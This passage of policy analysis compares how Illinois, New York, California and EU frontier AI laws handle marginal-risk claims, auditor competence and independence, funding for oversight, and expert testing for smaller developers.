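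The Illinois General Assembly limited one form of the marginal-risk argument. Developers may disregard information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company could point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's open-weight model. If other legislatures copied this rule, developers could no longer excuse each release by pointing to the previous one.

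### Whether any law supplies expertise

A company that is legally required to assess risk may still lack people who can do the work. Illinois' auditors will need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's job is to check whether the company has followed the Act and its own framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had run every biology test it promised without judging whether those were the right tests, and the audit team doesn't have to include a biologist.

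These audits could make specialists harder for smaller developers to hire. Every company above the revenue threshold will need an auditor each year, and many people with the right experience already work for the few firms that test models. Over time, steady demand might lead more people to enter the field.

New York is setting up an office with the power to make rules and will charge large developers to fund its oversight, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could use that money to hire biologists and security experts, and could use its rules to explain what a good assessment contains. California's law created a group to plan a public computing cluster, which might eventually help a university run tests but would not help it interpret the results.

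The EU comes closest to supplying expertise. Its AI Office brings evaluators together and has commissioned biology tests from a group that includes SecureBio. It may also give small companies support or resources if they ask, but a developer that asks has no guarantee of getting a specialist's time before its release date.

A legislature could go further by giving any small developer that has to assess its model the right to have a public institute test it. A levy on large developers, like New York's, would pay for the tests. None of the four laws appears to contain such a right.
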